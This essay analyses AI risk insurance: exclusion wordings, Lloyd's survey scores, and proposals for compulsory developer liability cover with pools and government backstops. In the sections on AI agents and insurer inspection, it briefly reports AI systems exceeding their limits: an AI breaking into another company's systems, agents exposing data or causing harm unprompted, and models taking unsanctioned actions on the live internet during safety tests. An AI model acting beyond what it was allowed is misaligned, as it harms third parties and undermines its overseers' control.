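For most businesses that use AI, limits of $25–50 million may be ample. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, the airline lost 812 Canadian dollars. Gaps in coverage are a larger problem than the limits. For instance, AXA XL's AI endorsement to its cyber policies mainly serves companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, and the Geneva Association (2025) warns that it may not apply to customers of services such as ChatGPT.

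Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. They may not pay that much at renewal, but their answers give insurers a reason to cover some AI losses rather than exclude them all.

### Opinion and practice at Lloyd's

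In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members how AI might cause insured losses. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, to a list of 65 scenarios, and analysed the four scenarios that drew the most responses. Respondents rated each scenario's "viability", roughly how likely it was, and "magnitude", the share of a typical policy limit that the loss would use up. The Association multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25.

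| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| A company recalls a harmful product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |
| A self-driving car's error injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| An AI malfunction shuts down a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |

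The Association's commentary also gives slightly lower scores for the professional advice scenario, 2.73 for viability and 10.37 overall, but the rating is "moderate" with either set of scores. For that scenario, 58% of respondents thought a loss might reach the full policy limit, yet 89% considered clients' risk management adequate.

These numbers are weak evidence about actual losses. Each scenario drew six to 19 responses, the Association had no claims data, and underwriters often did not know whether their customers used AI. The scores describe one loss at a time, so they don't measure accumulation, the reason Lloyd's gave for its 2022 cyber rule. The survey does suggest that London underwriters were only modestly concerned about everyday AI mistakes in mid-2025.

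Hopkins gave the presentation on the absolute exclusion to the Association's Wordings Forum in April 2026. The wording is a law firm's example, not one of the Association's model clauses, and the presentation does not oblige any syndicate to use it. There is no public sign that Lloyd's has issued an AI requirement like its cyber one. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions none, although the press could have missed a technical bulletin to managing agents.

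### A closer match with the silent cyber rule

The exclusions for AI and for state-backed cyberattacks differ on nearly every point that matters to a customer.

| | Lloyd's 2022 rule | CG 40 47 | Absolute AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | Lloyd's, on all syndicates selling standalone cyber policies | Each insurer, by choice | Each insurer, by choice |
| Are small losses covered? | Yes, if the insurer wishes | No | No |
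| What triggers it | War, or a state-backed attack that significantly impairs a state | Injury or damage arising out of generative AI | Anyone's actual or alleged use of AI, or the customer's statements about it |
| What the insurer must prove | In peacetime, that a state was responsible and that the attack badly harmed a state | That the system was generative AI and that the harm arose out of it | That the claim is connected with AI, for which an allegation may be enough |

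A better precedent is Lloyd's 2020 rule that insurers must either grant or exclude cyber cover in every policy. That rule also applied to losses of any size, and it was meant to settle whether a policy covered a technology it had been written without considering. Lyons (2026, *Arising Out of AI?*) and Fenwick both compare the AI exclusions to the earlier changes to silent cyber cover. The 2022 rule solved a different problem. By then insurers were knowingly selling cyber cover, and Lloyd's removed the part it thought could ruin several syndicates at once.

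The 2020 precedent is also imperfect. A company that lost cyber cover from its property policy could buy a standalone cyber policy in an established market, whereas separate AI insurance is new, narrow and small. Cyber exclusions also remove fairly distinct events, such as a hack or a system failure, but employees use AI in nearly every task, so its part in a loss is harder to isolate. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* warns that the methods insurers used on silent cyber may not work for AI.

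### Insurers' reasons and Marsh's objections

Insurers have good reasons for caution. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Testudo, which sells AI insurance, reports that US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, from a very low base. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire production run of faulty goods, so one error leads to thousands of claims.

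The Geneva Association tested generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues name the three that stood out:

- the largest possible loss is too high;
- the average loss is too high;
- customers know far more about their AI systems than insurers do.

CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss in one passage, but the Association expects that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to study. It also calls the ratings subjective and open to debate.

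Only the third failure does much to justify a broad exclusion. An insurer that cannot tell how a customer uses AI will struggle to price cover for even small claims, and the customers with the most dangerous systems may be the most eager to buy it. Yet insurers have long covered professional firms without watching their staff work, and the Lloyd's Market Association suggests that relying on AI may be much like relying on junior employees. Insurers can also ask customers how they use AI, and Hopkins proposes questions for the application form about who checks the AI's output and what qualifications they have.

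An insurer can limit very large losses while still covering small ones. For example, suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 5% yearly chance of an ordinary AI mistake costing $100,000. The insurer expects 50 claims and $5 million in losses a year. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that a fault in a widely used AI model costs every customer $2 million at once, for a total of $2 billion. Excluding all AI losses would remove coverage for both the ordinary mistakes and the shared fault. A $100,000 sublimit on each customer's AI losses would still cover every ordinary mistake in full, and would reduce the insurer's loss from the shared fault to $100 million.

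*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that where AI only changes an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss, so excluding it would cause disputes and gaps in cover. Marsh had raised a similar problem of proof with the cyber clauses, which it opposed partly because it was hard to prove who had carried out an attack.

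The absolute wording gives some certainty that a narrower exclusion would not, because any involvement of AI is enough to exclude a claim. Insurers could defend it on that ground, but the certainty is of little use to the customer. As AI spreads into email, accounting and design software, an insurer could connect almost any claim with it, and a company might pay for professional liability insurance that covers hardly any of its work. The argument is weaker for CG 40 47, because "arising out of" leaves a court to decide how close the connection must be. In the furniture maker's case, the cause could be the chatbot's draft or the two people who missed the error.

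Marsh has an interest in wide cover because it sells insurance to the companies that would lose it, and Doyle conceded that there have been very few claims so far. Studer's point about causes is still sound, and it is strongest against exclusions with no minimum loss. Adding a minimum would not end the disputes about causation, but it would limit them to rare and very large claims.

### AI agents and LMA 5567

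AI agents can also cause harm that nobody instructed them to cause. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for them. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing cover instead, as Carrier Management (2026) reported. QBE, for example, will still pay for a conventional cyber incident if AI caused it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into another company's systems without any state's involvement. None of the four model clauses, from LMA 5567 (the mildest) to LMA 5564 (the strictest), would exclude losses from a similar intrusion from the victim's cyber policy, because a cyber operation, as the clauses define it, requires a state's involvement.

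The size of the harm makes no difference if no state was responsible. An AI agent acting on its own could damage a thousand companies and shut down a country's hospitals, and LMA 5567 would not exclude any of those companies' losses.

The victim's insurer could then try to recover its money from the company that ran the agent. If that company's professional liability policy contained the absolute AI exclusion, its own insurer would pay nothing, so the company could be uninsured for an incident that the victim's policy fully covered.

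A company may also lack cover when its own AI agent harms it. Many cyber policies pay only after a security event such as unauthorised access. If a company lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses and the agent exposes customer data, there may have been no unauthorised access. The insurer could then refuse the claim without relying on any exclusion.

Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing a narrower exclusion, for events in which one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. This would be the closest AI equivalent of Lloyd's 2022 rule, because a business would keep its cover for ordinary mistakes. Attribution would again be a problem, because an insurer refusing a claim would have to show that the same model had contributed to losses at many companies, and the model's developer would hold much of the evidence.

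## Proposals to make AI developers carry liability insurance

The companies that develop the largest AI models have far less liability insurance than they may need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the multibillion-dollar claims against the company.

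Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that some of the money was to come from Anthropic's own funds, and Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) confirms that insurance did not pay for all of it. Both companies have reportedly explored captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. CSIS points out that a captive can pass some risk on to reinsurers but otherwise only divides up the company's own balance sheet.

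Anthropic warned about much larger losses in its share prospectus, published in October 2026. Its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Prospectuses list many unlikely misfortunes, partly to protect the company from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The claim about the insurance market is more credible, because Aon's Kevin Kalinich had already told the Financial Times that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model developers.

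AI developers use contracts to limit their liability to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap this liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, though OpenAI and its main competitors promise to cover some intellectual property claims. Compulsory insurance would matter most to strangers injured by an AI system, who have signed no such contract.

### The case for compulsory insurance

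The argument for requiring insurance starts with liability. If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers have a financial reason to prevent it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report for California's government, Weil and Arnold (2025) say that insurance probably will not work without this liability. A liability policy pays only what the customer legally owes, so a developer that owed nothing could buy one for almost nothing and would have no reason to become safer. Weil and Arnold add that liability rises automatically with the risk and lets developers choose their precautions, since they often know best which ones are worth the cost.

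But a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $4 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year (0.005 × $20 billion), but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $10 million, so the developer would not pay for it.

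Insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $20 billion, its premium would be at least $100 million a year. An insurer that inspected the company and confirmed the safety measure was in place could cut the premium by about $50 million. The developer would then gain by spending the $30 million on the measure.

The calculation depends heavily on the amount of cover. If the law required only $1 billion, the safety measure would reduce the premium by about $2.5 million. The developer would also save $10 million from its own lower risk, but the total of $12.5 million would still be too little for it to spend $30 million on the measure.

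Requiring a small amount of insurance also changes little for a rich developer. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor, so it could probably have paid a $900 million claim without insurance. An undated memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, defends insurance mainly for AI companies with little capital, because it still improves their incentives.

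### Bengio, Weil and Trout

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is the best-known supporter of these proposals. A Financial Times article was headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance", but Bengio (2025) was more cautious when he shared it, writing that liability insurance could be an excellent market-based incentive for safety and was "an option worth considering".

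Gabriel Weil, a law professor, puts more weight on liability itself. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. The same rule applies to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. The essay concedes that some harms are too large for any court to compensate. If an AI system killed a million people, even $1 million for each death would come to $1 trillion, more than 3,000 times OpenAI's highest reported cover. In his academic work, Weil proposes punitive damages to address this. When a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked an uninsurable one, a court would make the developer pay extra for the larger risk.

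Cristian Trout takes the nuclear comparison furthest. In two 2024 papers, Trout proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the worst incidents, up to a fixed amount, and should have to insure that liability. Victims could claim only against the developer, not its suppliers or customers. A compulsory government scheme would cover losses beyond what private insurers can bear and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Trout now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but completed the research before joining.

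As CSIS describes them, the main American AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 do not require developers to carry liability insurance. Illinois and New York require outside audits of developers of the largest models, and Connecticut will license verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire licensed verifiers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires reports on risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). California goes further with driverless cars, requiring companies that test them to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or otherwise.

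### A $1 billion policy and a $20 billion disaster

Suppose a law requires the developer in the earlier example to hold $1 billion of cover, and the $20 billion disaster happens. If the policy's only restriction is its limit, the insurer pays $1 billion and the developer pays its $4 billion, leaving victims with $15 billion of uncompensated harm. Before the disaster, the insurer expected to lose $5 million a year from this risk (0.005 × $1 billion), so it had some reason to inspect the developer and press for precautions.

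Now suppose the policy excludes catastrophes, defined as events causing more than $10 billion of harm. The insurer pays nothing, and victims lose another $1 billion. The developer has still complied with the law, because it holds a policy with the required limit.

The exclusion also removes the insurer's financial reason to test for dangers that arise only in a catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Checks on ordinary failures might still prevent some disasters. The threshold also creates an odd incentive, because the insurer would owe $1 billion after a $9 billion disaster but nothing after a $20 billion one.

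Even without an exclusion, a policy limit weakens the insurer's incentive to reduce risk. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of a $20 billion disaster has a reason to prevent it but none to reduce the loss to $5 billion, because it would pay $1 billion either way. An exclusion is worse because it also removes the insurer's reason to prevent the disaster.

An industry pool and a government backstop (a promise to pay losses above the private amounts) are two ways to raise more money for victims. In the table below, five other developers pay $2 billion each into the pool, and the backstop covers the remaining losses.

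| Who bears the $20 billion loss | Insurer | Developer | Other developers | Government | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion limit, no exclusion | $1bn | $4bn | $0 | $0 | $15bn |
| Same limit, with a catastrophe exclusion | $0 | $4bn | $0 | $0 | $16bn |
| No exclusion, with a pool | $1bn | $4bn | $10bn | $0 | $5bn |
| No exclusion, with a pool and a backstop | $1bn | $4bn | $10bn | $5bn | $0 |

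### Banning catastrophe exclusions

The simplest remedy is to forbid catastrophe exclusions in compulsory policies. British motor insurance law similarly prevents an insurer from refusing to compensate a crash victim because the policy excluded drivers of a certain age or cars in poor condition. The victim never agreed to the policy, and an exclusion would defeat the purpose of making drivers buy insurance.

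The limit on a developer's liability policy provides most of the protection that insurers would say they need from the largest losses. Lloyd's was worried about losses accumulating across thousands of cyber policies, but only a few developers make the most advanced AI models. An insurer that sold policies with $1 billion limits to ten of them could lose at most $10 billion on those policies, however bad the disaster. If it also insured businesses that use the same models, it would have to count those losses as well.

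The harder problem is that insurers might refuse to sell the required coverage. A $1 billion requirement is more than three times the highest coverage reported for OpenAI. If no insurer offered that much without an exclusion, the mandate would stop developers from operating, giving insurers a veto over AI development. Some people who fear advanced AI might welcome a halt, but legislators should decide openly whether to impose one. They could avoid one by first requiring an amount that insurers already sell and raising it over time, though $300 million would pay for only 1.5% of the $20 billion disaster.

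### Pools and the American nuclear law

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows how a pool can provide more cover than one insurer will sell. Private insurers were unwilling on their own to cover nuclear power stations. Under the current rules, each large plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large US reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion.

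CSIS prefers this model to the American terrorism programme because companies keep their own money at stake. It cites a sketch by AIUC and its co-authors of an AI version, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS also describes the federal government as standing behind both nuclear layers, but the legal commitment is looser. The Act caps the operators' liability at the combined amount, and Congress has undertaken only to consider further compensation if an accident exceeds that amount.

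A pool gives companies a reason to watch each other, since each may have to pay for a competitor's mistakes. But AI developers guard their research closely, and competition law may restrict what they can share. There are also few developers to split the bill. Nuclear operators divide the cost among 95 reactors, whereas five AI companies might struggle to pay $2 billion each if the disaster had also scared away their investors.

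CSIS lists other differences between nuclear power and AI. American reactors are in known places under a single regulator, and an accident at one causes local losses. AI models run inside millions of business processes, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator. These differences are a strong objection to copying the nuclear rules for customers' losses, but a weaker objection to a mandate for developers, who are far fewer and easier to identify than the businesses that use their models.

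### The terrorism programme and public money

According to Insurance Business, insurers restricted terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, until governments introduced backstops. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the government shares the largest losses. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in total.

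The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as terrorism. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so even a public and violent attack may not lead to a decision. An AI event would be harder to certify because someone would have to show that a model caused the harm and decide whether failures at a thousand companies over six months were one event or many.

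CSIS wants Congress to settle the terms in advance by specifying the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies it. Congress can easily name an official, but it may struggle to define the failure, because the next dangerous one may be of a kind that nobody has described yet. A test based mainly on the size of the loss would be safer, although victims would still have to prove that AI caused the loss.

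The deeper problem is moral hazard: people take less care when someone else will pay. In the example, the backstop covers $5 billion of a loss that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $25 million a year. If the government charges nothing for this cover, it subsidises the riskiest developers most. AIUC's report warns that the terrorism programme already works as a subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard.

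A free government backstop is probably more dangerous for AI than for terrorism, because an AI developer decides which models to build and how carefully to test them, while an office owner can do little to prevent a terrorist attack. A developer that expects a rescue may take more risks even if the government never has to pay, so CSIS's argument that an unused backstop would cost nothing is true only of public spending. Trout's risk-based fees would reduce this problem if the government could estimate the risk, which private insurers cannot yet do with confidence.

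### Insurers as safety inspectors

Every version of the proposal relies on insurers to make developers safer. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers had done little to improve security.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because most companies had to report only breaches of personal data. Even insurers' own claims records were a poor guide to future losses when attackers changed tactics. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

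Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires that did not measure how well a company had set up its protections. They based premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often did not lower its premium. Better inspections were possible, but insurers feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. Lawyers also kept details out of incident investigations in case someone used them in court, so insurers could not learn which protections had failed.

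Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, except with risks such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to measure. For other risks, they fear that insurers will help developers limit their legal liability, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards, without reducing the danger. They would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

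The best evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which is a different kind of market. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to inspect each one thoroughly. A $1 billion policy for an AI developer with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim would cost at least $10 million a year, which could pay for a team of specialists. But specialists can only reward precautions they know to be effective, and nobody has loss records for an AI catastrophe.

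CSIS accepts the study's account of cyber insurance and argues that governments can build what was missing. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, with confidential reports like those pilots file about near misses. Near misses are the most promising source of data on catastrophes because they can reveal a danger before it causes a large loss. In August 2026, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer could use results like these to compare developers, but it would still have to guess how often such incidents would lead to a disaster.

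The second part of the CSIS reply is independent verification, in which licensed experts inspect AI systems against a published standard. AIUC already requires customers to meet its own standard and undergo outside tests every quarter. CSIS has an interest here because Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored its report.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio proposals bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they inspect. It adds that insurers relying on a verifier's report would still risk their own money. But if the policy excludes catastrophes, the insurer would lose nothing when a verifier missed a catastrophic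 danger.
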